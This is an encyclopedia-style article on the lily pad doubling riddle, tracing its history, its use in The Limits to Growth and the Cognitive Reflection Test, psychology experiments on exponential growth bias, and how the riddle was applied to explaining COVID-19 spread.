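# The lily pad puzzle: doubling ponds and why exponential trends surprise

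## The riddle, its arithmetic and its early history

The lily pad puzzle is a riddle about exponential growth, which is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days, though many people answer 24.

In this wording, the puzzle is the third and last question of Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, which tests whether people check a tempting wrong answer. People have also used the pond to explain the spread of COVID-19, and writers on artificial intelligence, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, have used it to illustrate technical progress. All of these uses rely on simple arithmetic and on assumptions that few real ponds would meet.

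### Solving it backwards

The riddle is easier to solve by working backwards, because the patch's starting size is unknown. The patch doubles daily and fills the lake on day 48, so it covered half the lake on day 47, a quarter on day 46 and an eighth on day 45. In general, it covered 2^−k of the lake k days before the end. On day 41, a week before the lake was full, the patch covered 1/128 of it, or about 0.8%, and more than 99% of the water was still open.

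People who answer 24 halve the time along with the area, which would be correct if the patch grew by the same area every day. Because the patch doubles daily, it covers only 2^−24 of the lake on day 24, about one part in 17 million. On a lake of 1 square kilometre, that is slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper. On day 0, the patch would cover about 0.004 square millimetres, a speck roughly as wide as a hair. No lily plant is that small, so the 48 days are not biologically realistic.

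The answer also follows because each doubling adds as much area as the patch already covers. On the last day the lilies spread over half the lake, the same area they took the previous 47 days to cover.

The time a quantity growing exponentially takes to double is its doubling time, here one day. The level at which growth must stop is its limit, here the area of the lake. Suppose the owner notices the lilies when they cover a share f of the lake. The time left between that moment and the full lake is the warning time:

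warning time = doubling time × log₂(1/f)

The logarithm counts the doublings it takes to go from a fraction f of the lake to all of it. An owner who notices the lilies at 10% cover has 3.3 days left, one who notices at 1% has 6.6, and one who notices at 0.1% has ten. Each tenfold reduction in the cover at which the owner notices adds the same 3.3 days. Slowing the growth helps more. If the lilies doubled every two days instead of every day, all these warning times would be twice as long. Cutting the lilies back once helps much less. Clearing half the patch on day 47 gains the owner only one day, because it returns the patch to its size on day 46.

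A bigger lake also adds little time. A lake twice as large fills on day 49, and one four times as large fills on day 50. Amazing Maths' *Puzzling Cartoon*, a worksheet from Université Laval in Quebec, changes the number of lilies instead. If one lily covers a pond in 30 days, two lilies take 29 days, because starting with two skips only the first doubling.

The same arithmetic applies to anything that grows by a fixed percentage a year, with a doubling time in years of roughly 70 divided by the percentage. World oil consumption grew by about 7% a year until the 1970s, so it doubled about every ten years. The systems analyst Donella Meadows (1989) calculated that if the entire Earth consisted of high-grade crude oil and consumption kept growing at that rate, the oil would last 342 years, or about 34 doublings.

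The lake's size does matter if the owner watches for a patch of fixed area, say one square metre, rather than for a share f of the lake. On the lake of 1 square kilometre, a square metre is a millionth of the surface. The lilies cover that much around day 28, which leaves about 20 days before the lake is full. The surprise therefore depends partly on what the owner watches, because measuring the patch shows it doubling every day, even though the lake looks almost empty for six weeks.

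### Why the curve has no knee

The patch doubles every day, but on an ordinary graph of cover against time, the line seems to lie flat for weeks before it shoots upward. People often call the place where it seems to turn the "knee" of the curve, and wrongly speak as though the growth changed there.

A graph of days 24 to 48, with the full lake at the top of the vertical axis, is identical to a graph of days 0 to 24 with the A4-sized patch at the top. Both have the same knee, although the lake looked empty throughout the first 24 days. If the graph of days 24 to 48 is extended by a week, the old knee sinks into the flat part and a new one appears about a week later.

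An exponential curve drawn on ordinary axes bends most sharply where its slope on the page is 1/√2, an angle of about 35 degrees. Stretching the vertical axis to twice its height moves that point one doubling time earlier. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward stands for multiplication by the same factor, the curve becomes a straight line. If growth seems to "take off" on day 43, that date mostly reflects the choice of axis.

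### A pond that slows down

The lilies in the riddle keep doubling at the same rate until they cover the pond, then stop abruptly. Living things seldom grow this way, because crowding usually slows them first. The simplest model of this slowdown is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a limit.

A logistic pond changes the rule slightly, so that the ratio of covered to open water doubles each day instead of the covered area. While the lilies are sparse, nearly all the water is open, and the two rules give almost the same growth. Later, the covered area in the logistic pond falls well short of doubling each day because less open water remains.

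Start both ponds with lilies on 1/129 of the surface, so that the ratio of covered to open water is 1 to 128. The percentages covered are then:

| Day | Exponential pond | Logistic pond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 49.6 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 99.2 | 50.0 |
| 8 | full | 66.7 |
| 9 | full | 80.0 |
| 10 | full | 88.9 |

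After seven days the exponential pond is 99% full and the logistic pond is half full. Growth in the logistic pond is fastest on day 7, its inflection point, and then slows as the cover approaches 100% without reaching it.

On day 3, though, the ponds differ by only about a third of a percentage point, too little for anyone standing on the bank to tell which one they were looking at. More careful curve-fitting would not help much, since a small error in measuring the lilies would outweigh the difference. To predict on day 3 whether the growth will slow, and at what level, the owner needs information about lilies and ponds that the first three days of data do not contain.

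The slowdown gives little extra time to an owner who wants to act before the lilies cover half the water. The exponential pond is half covered on day 6 and the logistic pond on day 7.

### Lilies, eggs and bacteria

Stories about doubling are much older than the lily pad puzzle. In the legend of the chessboard, a king promises one grain for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on, but cannot supply the total. *Recreational Mathematics*, a chapter in an American Mathematical Society book, credits the problem to ibn Khallikan.

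The lily itself was in print by 27 October 1939, in the New Zealand Listener's *And Still Easier* (1939). In this version the lily fills one square foot in one day, doubles daily, and covers a lake in 237 days. Readers had to find the day on which it filled half the surface, which is day 236. The magazine told them they need not work out the area of the lake, which it described as "of quite considerable dimensions". At that rate the lily would cover about 12 acres on day 20 and some 10^70 square metres on day 237, more than a million billion times the cross-section of the observable universe.

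This may not be the first version of the lily puzzle. The German puzzle author Heinrich Hemme (2013) tried to trace the problems in one of his collections to their inventors and found this almost impossible, because hardly any puzzle writer names a source. He listed the oldest source he could find for each problem, but thought it unlikely that this was the inventor. Newspapers of the period also printed the idea without lilies. In the Bay of Plenty Beacon's *The Answer* (1943), again from New Zealand, the number of eggs in a basket doubles every minute. The basket is full in an hour, so it is half full after 59 minutes.

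Later variants change the setting or the number of days. Population Education's *Population Riddles* (2017) puts a bacterium in a bottle at 11 p.m. and has the population double every minute until the bottle is full at midnight, so it is half full at 11:59. NRICH's *Water Lilies*, a classroom problem from the University of Cambridge, gives the lilies 17 days. People also pass on the 48-day version by word of mouth. In the USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Lilypad Doubles in Size*, a student in Los Angeles recalled in 2024 that an uncle had put it to him when he was about 14. Whatever the number of days, the answer is always one doubling period before the end.

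### The pond in The Limits to Growth

The riddle became a warning about growth in 1972. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of the world for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, industrialists and officials. The model tracked population, industrial output, food, pollution and nonrenewable resource use. The team found that if existing trends continued, growth would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would likely then decline suddenly.

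In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) told what they called a French riddle for children. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days, choking everything else in it. The owner decides not to worry until it covers half the pond, which happens on the 29th day, leaving one day to act. In a footnote, they thank M. Robert Lattes for telling them the riddle. A French origin remains possible, but an English-language version from New Zealand is 33 years older. Lester Brown, founder of the Worldwatch Institute, took the title of his 1978 book *The Twenty-Ninth Day* from the riddle.

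The pond was meant to illustrate how suddenly exponential growth seems to approach a fixed limit. Its first serious application, in the second chapter of *The Limits to Growth*, was to farmland. The book estimated that at most 3.2 billion hectares were suitable for farming and that about half of this was already cultivated, which corresponds to the 29th day of the riddle. World population was then doubling about every 33 years, and at 0.4 hectares per person the book projected a desperate shortage of land before 2000. Higher yields would delay the shortage, but each doubling of productivity would gain only about 30 years, just as doubling the size of the lake gains only one day.

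Even so, the authors expected food prices to rise well before the shortage arrived, and some people to starve while others shifted to poorer diets. The lily pond riddle includes no warning sign comparable to rising prices.

The best-known objection starts from that omission. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it or switch to something else, and producers look for new deposits and better methods. The limit moves, and growth slows before reaching it. On this view, the riddle assumes the two things most in dispute, a fixed pond and a lily that never responds to crowding. Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and the environment, objected for a different reason. In *Limits to Growth Revisited*, Smil (2005) called it a truism that exponential growth in material consumption cannot last, and he doubted that even the most ardent techno-optimist had ever believed otherwise.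 If he is right, the riddle makes a point that nobody denied, and the disagreement is about when growth will stop and what will stop it.

Meadows and colleagues took prices into account, using chromium as their example. At the 1970 rate of use, known reserves would have lasted about 420 years. With use growing at 2.6% a year, they would last 95 years, and five times the reserves would last only 154. Meadows and colleagues then ran a fuller model that included extraction costs, better mining technology and substitution by other metals. In that run, the price stayed low for a long time and then climbed steeply, users turned to substitutes, and mining all but ceased after 125 years, with about 5% of the original supply still in the ground. Prices therefore turned a sudden end into a decline in the model. How long the decline takes depends on the assumptions about technology and substitutes,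 so a critic could accept the model's structure but reject the 125-year figure.

Donella Meadows gave a more general answer in *Futures Terrible and Terrific*, in the Los Angeles Times of 29 January 1989. She said the book had set out twelve possible futures rather than made predictions. She granted that conservation, substitution, new technology or regulation may overcome a given limit, but argued that if growth continues, it will meet another limit or the same one again. If each car's tailpipe emits half as much pollution but the number of tailpipes doubles, the air is no cleaner. Americans had spent $70 billion on sewage treatment since 1972, she wrote, and were putting nearly as much organic waste into their streams as before.

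She added that the owner in the riddle can see exactly how much water is left and can cut the lilies back in a day, whereas real signals are noisy and late, and the response to them is slow. Sixteen years passed between the first warning about the ozone layer and an international agreement on the pollutants, and she expected another ten before the agreement took full effect. Over those 26 years, a quantity growing at 7% a year would increase nearly sixfold. The useful warning time is whatever remains after subtracting the time it takes to act, and this may be nothing.

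The reply's reasoning holds only if growth continues, and that assumption has fared worst of any in the puzzle. Oil consumption did not keep doubling every decade. Population is the clearer case. The Limits to Growth (1972) projected about 7 billion people by around 2000, barring a sharp rise in deaths, and four times the 1972 population, or about 14 billion, within 60 years if fertility fell no faster than it had before. The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000 and passed 8 billion in 2022, far below that path. Parents had fewer children, and the 33-year doubling time used in the farmland calculation lengthened while there was still land to plough.

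## The puzzle as a psychology test, and experiments on judging growth

Meadows and colleagues told the riddle to teach people about growth, but psychologists have also used it to study the people who answer it. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the lily pad puzzle the last item of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). The first item is to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten springs to mind. The second is to find how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, though 100 is tempting.

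All three questions are easy to understand once explained. Frederick proposed that each suggests a quick wrong answer, and that people who stop to check that answer will mostly find the right one.

Over 26 months from January 2003, 3,428 people took the test in 35 studies. Only 17% got all three questions right, and 33% got none. The results varied widely from place to place:

| Where people took the test | People | None right | All three right |
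|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 61 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton | 121 | 18% | 26% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 746 | 25% | 25% |
| Harvard | 51 | 20% | 20% |
| Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1,267 | 31% | 14% |
| Toledo | 138 | 64% | 5% |

Most of the 3,428 participants were students, many at selective universities, so the general public would probably do worse. The Harvard row deserves little weight because it covers only one student choir.

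Frederick reported total scores rather than the share of people who solved each question, so his results give only a range for the lily pad puzzle. The 17% who got all three questions right must have solved it, and the 33% who got none right must have missed it, so between 17% and 67% answered 47. Across the three questions, about 41% of answers were correct.

### Does 24 come to mind first?

Frederick gave several reasons to think so. The wrong answers 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days far outnumbered all others. People who answered correctly had often considered the wrong answer first, and some had crossed out 10 cents in the margin beside 5 cents, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents to the bat and ball problem also thought it was easier, guessing that 92% of others would solve it, while those who solved it guessed 62%. Most of this evidence concerns the bat and ball, so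 for the lily pad puzzle the argument rests mainly on how common the answer 24 is and on the similarity between the questions.

Not all of the evidence has held up. Frederick wrote that people do much better on a version with a banana and a bagel, which cost 37 cents together and differ by 13 cents, because no easy answer comes to mind. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, cite a later experiment in which 58% still got that version wrong. They also cite a study in which people who solved the CRT questions were more confident than those who missed them, which fits badly with the idea that most people are careless and sure of their first answer.

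The test became popular because scores on it predicted other choices. In Frederick's data, 60% of people with full marks chose $3,800 next month over $3,400 this month, compared with 35% of those who scored zero. When the choice was between $100 now and $140 in a year, 37% and 22% chose to wait. The difference shrank or vanished for most choices over longer periods, and for choices about massages and tooth extractions. Low scorers also tended to be more averse to risk.

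The first of those choices involves exponential growth, though not obviously. The extra $400 is a return of about 12% for waiting one month, which compounds to 280% a year. Multiplying the monthly rate by twelve gives only 141%. High scorers may be more patient by temperament, or they may be better at seeing how good the offer is.

### Reflection or numerical skill

Sinayev and Peters tried to separate these explanations by splitting each CRT answer into two steps, first avoiding the tempting answer and then working out the right one. On the lily pad puzzle, someone who answers 24 fails the first step, while someone who answers 36 passes the first but fails the second. They measured reflection as the share of answers that were not the tempting one, and calculation as the share of those answers that were correct.

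Their first study surveyed 1,413 people online and tested whether they judged risks consistently. For example, a consistent person would never rate a visit to the dentist for a filling as more likely than a visit for any reason. The second study added choices for real money and questions about personal finances. In both studies, numerical skill explained why the CRT predicted good decisions, and reflection added nothing to that explanation.

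Sinayev and Peters's measure of reflection was noisy. Its internal consistency, which would be 1 if every question measured the same thing, was only 0.48 in the first study, and a noisy measure predicts poorly even when the trait behind it matters. However, they got a similar result with a statistical model that allows for such error. The finding is a reason to be wary of treating a low CRT score as a sign of impulsiveness. It does not show that reflection plays no part in solving the puzzle, because they were testing what predicts other decisions.

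On the lily pad puzzle, the two sides are closer than they sound. Hardly anyone finds 48 minus 1 difficult, but people miss that halving the area undoes one doubling. Sinayev and Peters count knowing which operation to use as numerical skill, while Frederick would say that most people could work that out if they stopped to think.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's language models reworded versions of the CRT questions, including ones about doubling. Among the models before ChatGPT, larger ones more often gave the tempting wrong answer, like 24 in the lily pad puzzle. ChatGPT mostly answered correctly, and it stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning. So a machine, at least, can answer correctly without a visible second step of checking.

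### A backward step is not a forecast

Hastily halving 48 is enough to explain the answer 24, since people make the same sort of slip on the bat-and-ball and widget problems, which involve no growth. The answer therefore doesn't prove that people cannot grasp exponential growth.

A correct answer doesn't show that someone can forecast exponential growth, either. A person can answer 47 by stepping back one day from a full lake without any idea how large the patch will be ten days after it covers a square metre. Forecasts like the second one are where people show exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to a straight line than it is.

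Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on how people judge exponential growth in 1975. They showed people an exponentially growing series, as five numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. A typical series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.72 (the constant e) times the one before, and five steps later the series reaches 22,026.

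To describe the answers, they used a model with two parameters. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the true exponent that people take into account, and α is their willingness to give large numbers, whatever the growth rate. Both would equal 1 for someone who extrapolated perfectly. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

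Those values imply large errors. With α at 1, β at 0.2 and true growth by a factor of e per step, a person expects the last number to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, over five steps, but it actually grows by a factor of 148. If the last number is 148, the person forecasts about 400 instead of 22,026. Repeating the last increase, from 55 to 148, five more times would give 613, so the forecast is below even a straight line through the last two points.

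With the same values, a pond owner would overestimate how long the lilies will take to cover the water. An owner with a β of 0.2 treats a daily doubling as growth of about 15% a day. Seeing 1/128 of the pond covered on day 41, this owner expects it to be fully covered in another 35 days, when it will take seven. Raising α to 1.1 lowers the estimate to about 21 days, still three times the actual time.

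### More observations, worse forecasts

The model fits people's answers, but it may not describe how they arrive at them. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe a class of "as-if" models meant only to predict beliefs or behaviour, and the formula can be read as one of these. Wagenaar believed it also described how people reason. When people extended a series one year at a time, they used the same multiplier at each step, which suggested to him that they were applying the right rule with the wrong growth rate.

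Gregory Jones, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, disagreed. He had proposed in 1977 that people continue the series as a polynomial, such as a quadratic curve, which bends upward but eventually falls far behind an exponential. He still defended that account in *Perception of inflation* (1984), using another researcher's data.

The two accounts predict opposite effects from adding data points. If people fit the simplest polynomial through the points, they will use a higher power when there are more points, and should forecast a larger number. If they instead judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring points, they should forecast a smaller number, because adding points makes those differences smaller.

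In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested whether extra data points improved the forecasts of 128 psychology students in Leiden. Every student saw series covering the same range, but with three, five or seven points. They had 20 seconds for each problem and were told to assume that nothing would hold the process back. For the series from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100, but the lines fitted to the students' answers give forecasts of roughly 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven.

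The polynomial account predicted students' answers well when they saw three points, where the simplest curve gives 737. It failed with five and seven points, where it gives 2,625 and 4,035. But even the students who saw three points had not become more sensitive to growth. Their β was slightly below zero, and only α had risen. Wagenaar and Timmers wrote that people who saw a few widely spaced numbers got a general feeling that the answer would be large.

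They had found the same effect without numbers. In *The pond-and-duckweed problem*, published in 1979, they showed people duckweed spreading over a pond, a setup that closely resembles the riddle. Here too, seeing more stages of the growth made the forecasts worse. A pond owner who checks the lilies more often gets better data but sees a smaller change each time, and so, judging by eye, may be less alarmed than a neighbour who visits once a week.

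### Turning the series upside down

People judge the same growth much better when it is shown as a decline. In 1977, Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* suggested describing population growth by the land per person, or inflation by the petrol a dollar buys. The falling counterpart of the series above starts at 22,026 and passes through 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 on its way to 3.

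They gave falling series to 35 students in Utrecht. Among those asked to predict a later value, the typical β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter came close to the correct answers. The worst quarter barely improved, with β still between 0.2 and 0.3. Ignoring α, an increase in β from 0.2 to 0.6 would cut the error after five steps from a factor of 55 to about 7.

A second group had to say when the series would reach a given level. The right answer was always 1980, and even students who did worse than most of the group were off by no more than two years. This matters for the riddle because the owner's question is also about timing.

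Timmers and Wagenaar thought that falling series help because the numbers shown already cover most of the distance to the answer, whereas in a rising series nearly all of the growth comes after the numbers shown. A second experiment was consistent with this explanation. Each of its 72 graphs showed a rising and a falling curve, drawn so that both would reach the edge at the same moment. One curve started slowly and sped up, as exponential growth does, while the other started fast and levelled off, as exponential decline does. Half of the graphs were mirror images, in which the curve that levelled off was the rising one. When 27 students were asked which curve would reach the edge first, 67% of their answers were the curve that levelled off.

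The number of patches of the current size that would fit in the lake is a better falling quantity to use than the share of open water. It is 128 on day 41, then 64, 32 and 16, and it reaches 1 when the lake is full. Open water is the more obvious choice, but it goes from 99% to 98% to 97% and looks reassuring until the last few days.

A logarithmic axis has a similar effect because it straightens the curve. Ciccione and colleagues (2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots of noisy trends. People extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated exponential growth, whether they pointed to a place on the graph or typed a number. The errors were smaller on a logarithmic axis, among people who knew more mathematics, and when a clean curve replaced the scattered points. The researchers could explain the pattern by supposing that people sometimes mistake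 an exponential for a quadratic, which revives part of Jones's idea.

### Are people wrong to expect a slowdown?

The low forecasts in these experiments are partly defensible. Most exponential growth outside a laboratory slows down, as it does in the logistic pond, and people who have learned this from experience will lower their forecasts. In the long run, they may forecast better than people who extend the exponential curve exactly.

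The habit of expecting growth to slow does not justify all of the errors. Wagenaar and Timmers had told their students to assume that the growth would continue unhindered. A forecast of 320 where the answer is 8,100 is also too low for most sensible guesses about a slowdown. The series had been more than doubling every year, and 320 is only slightly more than double its last value, 148. Whether to expect slowing should also depend on what is growing and how much room it has, and bare numbers don't show either.

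Another defence is that people know their intuition is poor and would use a calculator when the answer matters. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) tested this in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* with 14 questions about household finance. Students answered each question without help, then said how likely their answer was to be within 10% of the correct one and how much they would pay for a calculator. They then answered the same questions again with a calculator. The easiest task was to find the future value of an investment, and the hardest was to find the value of a plan with a new deposit every year.

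The students greatly overestimated their accuracy. On average, they were willing to pay too much for the calculator, and their offers were only weakly related to how much it helped them. They wanted it most when a question felt hard, but a calculator is of little use to someone who does not know what to calculate. Cordes and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people with a stronger bias tend to borrow more and save less, so these mistakes may cost them money.

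### How much depends on the 1975 experiment

Later researchers have relied heavily, perhaps too heavily, on Wagenaar and Sagaria's study. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study seriously flawed and notes that researchers cite it more and more. He presents it as a reminder of how readily even experienced, well-meaning researchers underestimate exponential dynamics, and he blames later researchers for repeating its errors for decades instead of correcting them.

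If Hamann is right, the β values of 0.20 and 0.04 should not be quoted as constants of human nature. The first of the 1977 experiments would also be somewhat weaker evidence, because it used only falling series and took its comparison with rising ones from the 1975 results.

The evidence for the bias does not depend on that study. The Leiden students of 1978 were a new group working on rising series, and their forecasts were too low by at least a factor of ten, whichever model one fits to them. Their β of 0.07 with five points can also stand in for the missing comparison, though they were different students working on steeper series. The 72 graphs included both curves that sped up and curves that levelled off, so they needed no outside comparison. Ciccione and colleagues collected new data 47 years later, using scatterplots instead of bare numbers, and again found that people underestimated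 exponential growth.

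## Explaining the spread of COVID-19

In 2020 people again used the riddle to warn about growth, this time in an epidemic. On 31 March the physicist Mano Singham (2020) retold it in his blog post *Understanding exponential growth during the pandemic*, with algae that double daily and cover a lake by day 30. He used it to show how hard explosive growth is to comprehend, while discussing a chart on which China and South Korea seemed to have curbed the virus. The economist Steffen Huck wrote about lilies again in WZB's *Von Seerosen, dem Coronavirus und guten Entscheidungen* (2020; "Of water lilies, the coronavirus and good decisions") and argued that decision-makers have to understand growth curves. In September 2021 Navarro (2021) used a 30-day pond in *Lily Pads and Epidemics* to explain exponential growth to the readers of a student newspaper.

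### Why early action looked excessive

Britain's early COVID-19 case counts looked much like the pond's first six weeks. *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, lists 42 confirmed cases by 28 February, including 12 new that day. At a steady 12 a day, the total would have taken more than two years to reach 10,000, which is about a tenth of the number of beds in the National Health Service. It passed 10,000 on 22 March, 23 days later.

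Even people raising the alarm could underestimate how fast cases were growing. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned that without drastic action cases could double every five or six days. Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, quoted the warning in The Conversation and put the actual doubling time in the UK at three to four days. Small differences in doubling time have large effects within a month. Over 30 days, cases grow 64-fold if they double every five days and 1,024-fold if they double every three.

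The count was also out of date. People take some days to fall ill after catching the virus, and then have to get a test and wait for the result. Suppose this takes 12 days and infections double every three days. The people in today's count caught the virus 12 days ago, and infections have doubled four times since, so the true total is 2⁴ = 16 times the count. Similarly, if lilies doubled every three days and covered a sixteenth of a pond in a 12-day-old photograph, they would cover the whole pond today.

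The delay also makes a measure look ineffective after it begins. If a lockdown stopped every new infection tonight, the count would still rise sixteenfold over the next 12 days. A lockdown that seemed excessive on the day it began would then seem useless for nearly two weeks.

Something close to this happened in Italy. Lombardy found its first 16 cases on 21 February 2020. According to the Accademia dei Lincei, the Italian science academy, about 200 people in Italy developed symptoms that day, but they entered the statistics much later.

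The factor of 16 assumes that testers eventually found every infection, but they did not. *100,000 infections every day*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, used a model to estimate that the UK was reporting fewer than 1% of infections, and that new infections were approaching 100,000 a day in the week of 16 to 23 March. More testing could also distort the trend. The US case count rose from 125 on 3 March to 1,004 on 10 March, and the biostatistician Nick Jewell noted in a story on Pulse Uganda that part of the jump probably came from increased testing.

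Waiting for clearer numbers therefore led to many more cases and deaths. The mathematician Andrew Hwang, also in The Conversation, put the US doubling time in early March at two and a half days or less, so each eight-day delay meant roughly ten times as many cases and deaths. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who had advised the British government, gave a more modest estimate, telling MPs that locking down a week earlier could have halved the death toll, according to Felix, the college's student newspaper.

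### Teaching people to see the doubling

People who underestimate the growth may object to measures they would otherwise accept. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested this in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, using Americans they recruited online in the second half of March 2020.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as one would expect if they assumed nearly linear growth. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, although their guesses for early in the week were higher.

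In the second study, half the participants first read, in three sentences, that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week curved upward more than those of the other participants, and they supported social distancing more.

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. One group gave only the final forecast, while the other first made four intermediate forecasts, three days apart. Both groups had all the information they needed, and the steps only made people more likely to use it. The group that worked in steps gave final forecasts that were 173% higher, or 2.7 times as large. It also expressed more support for distancing and a lockdown. In a statistical analysis, the higher forecasts accounted for the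 extra support.

Lammers and colleagues measured stated support minutes after the exercise, so nobody knows whether any participants later met fewer people. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, especially in the second study.

In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third study with 124 German politics students in November 2020. They found a similar bias, although they had expected a weaker one because the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months. The students who received help made forecasts 142% higher on average, but the help was stronger than in the third study because it included advice to double the number every three days.

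The effect on opinions was less consistent. Students who had received help were more in favour of limits on social contacts, but not significantly more in favour of closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. The one positive result could be due to chance, and it is not significant after a strict correction for testing four measures. With about 60 students in each group, the study could also have missed modest effects on the other three.

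Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspected that 10% to 15% of participants had answered carelessly or at random. Such answers push the average up, because a guess can be too high by millions but can't fall below zero. That makes the exact figure of 173% doubtful, but the German result suggests that the steps themselves raise forecasts.

### Rates, doubling times and days gained

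Politicians and journalists could describe the same epidemic as growing by 26% a day or as doubling every three days. Schonger and Sele (2020) tested whether the choice matters in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were shut, they told 459 university students about an imaginary country with 974 infections. Without measures, infections would grow by 26% a day. Hand-washing and distancing would cut this to 9% a day, or doubling every eight days.

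Some students received growth rates and others doubling times. Within each group, some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Nobody was supposed to use a calculator.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given a rate | Median answer, given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast spread | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
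| Cases after 30 days, slow spread | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to 1 million, fast spread | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to 1 million, slow spread | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by slowing the spread | 50 | 60 | 50 |

For the fast epidemic, adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600 cases after a month. The median guess based on a growth rate was 15,000, less than twice that. The median guess based on a doubling time corresponds to about eight doublings instead of ten. That is a much smaller mistake, but it still misses three-quarters of the cases.

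The students did worst at estimating the benefit of slowing the spread, which was the question that mattered for policy. The correct answer is the total under fast spread minus the total under slow spread. Most students who faced this question first gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own later estimates of the two totals. Someone could have a fair idea of how fast the disease would spread and still think hand-washing and distancing would achieve little.

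Asking about time instead of case numbers removed most of the error. Growing from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, which is 30 days if cases double every three days and 80 days if they double every eight. Miscounting by one doubling makes an answer in days wrong by three or eight days, but it makes an answer in cases wrong by a factor of two. The medians make the group look slightly more accurate than it was, because even with doubling times, 36% of students underestimated the number of days gained.

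Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Among students who estimated cases, 83% of those given a rate and 91% of those given a doubling time thought that most other participants had guessed too low. They were right, but most of them had also guessed too low.

Charts, like wording, affect how people understand exponential growth. In April 2020, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30 (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021). The vertical axis was either linear or logarithmic and ran to either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The 10,000-case axis imitated news charts that plotted a new outbreak beside Italy's, where the new one looked flat.

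People underestimated most when they saw an ordinary axis running to 10,000. The height of a logarithmic axis made no difference, and forecasts made with one were about right for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day. For the three fastest outbreaks, forecasts made with the logarithmic chart were clearly more accurate only than those made with the ordinary chart running to 10,000. The researchers had explained logarithmic scales beforehand, and a newspaper can't assume its readers have had that explanation.

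Two years into the pandemic, there was still little research on how people judge growing epidemics. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) describe a plan for a systematic review in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. By February 2022 they had found 11 suitable studies, which differed too much for them to combine the numerical results.

### How an epidemic differs from the pond

The German students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and had to estimate the total on 9 April. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have reached 1.6 million, but the real count was about 460,000. A guess of 500,000 would therefore have counted as exponential growth bias in the experiment, even though it was close to the real count.

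The doubling time had lengthened, which never happens in the riddle. People, unlike lilies, change their behaviour when they learn how far an infection has spread, and governments can order them to. Epidemiologists describe the effect with the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If it is 2.5 and people cut their contacts by 75%, it falls to about 0.6, and infections decline rather than just growing more slowly. LSHTM reported survey evidence that daily contacts in Britain fell sharply after the lockdown. That evidence doesn't establish how much of the fall was due to the order and how much would have happened anyway.

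An epidemic also runs out of people to infect, as the logistic pond runs out of open water. With a reproduction number of 2.5, growth stops once 60% of people are immune, because each infected person then infects only one other on average. Britain was far below that level in March 2020. A week of 100,000 infections a day would have reached about 1% of the population. The growth must therefore have stopped that spring mainly because people changed their behaviour.

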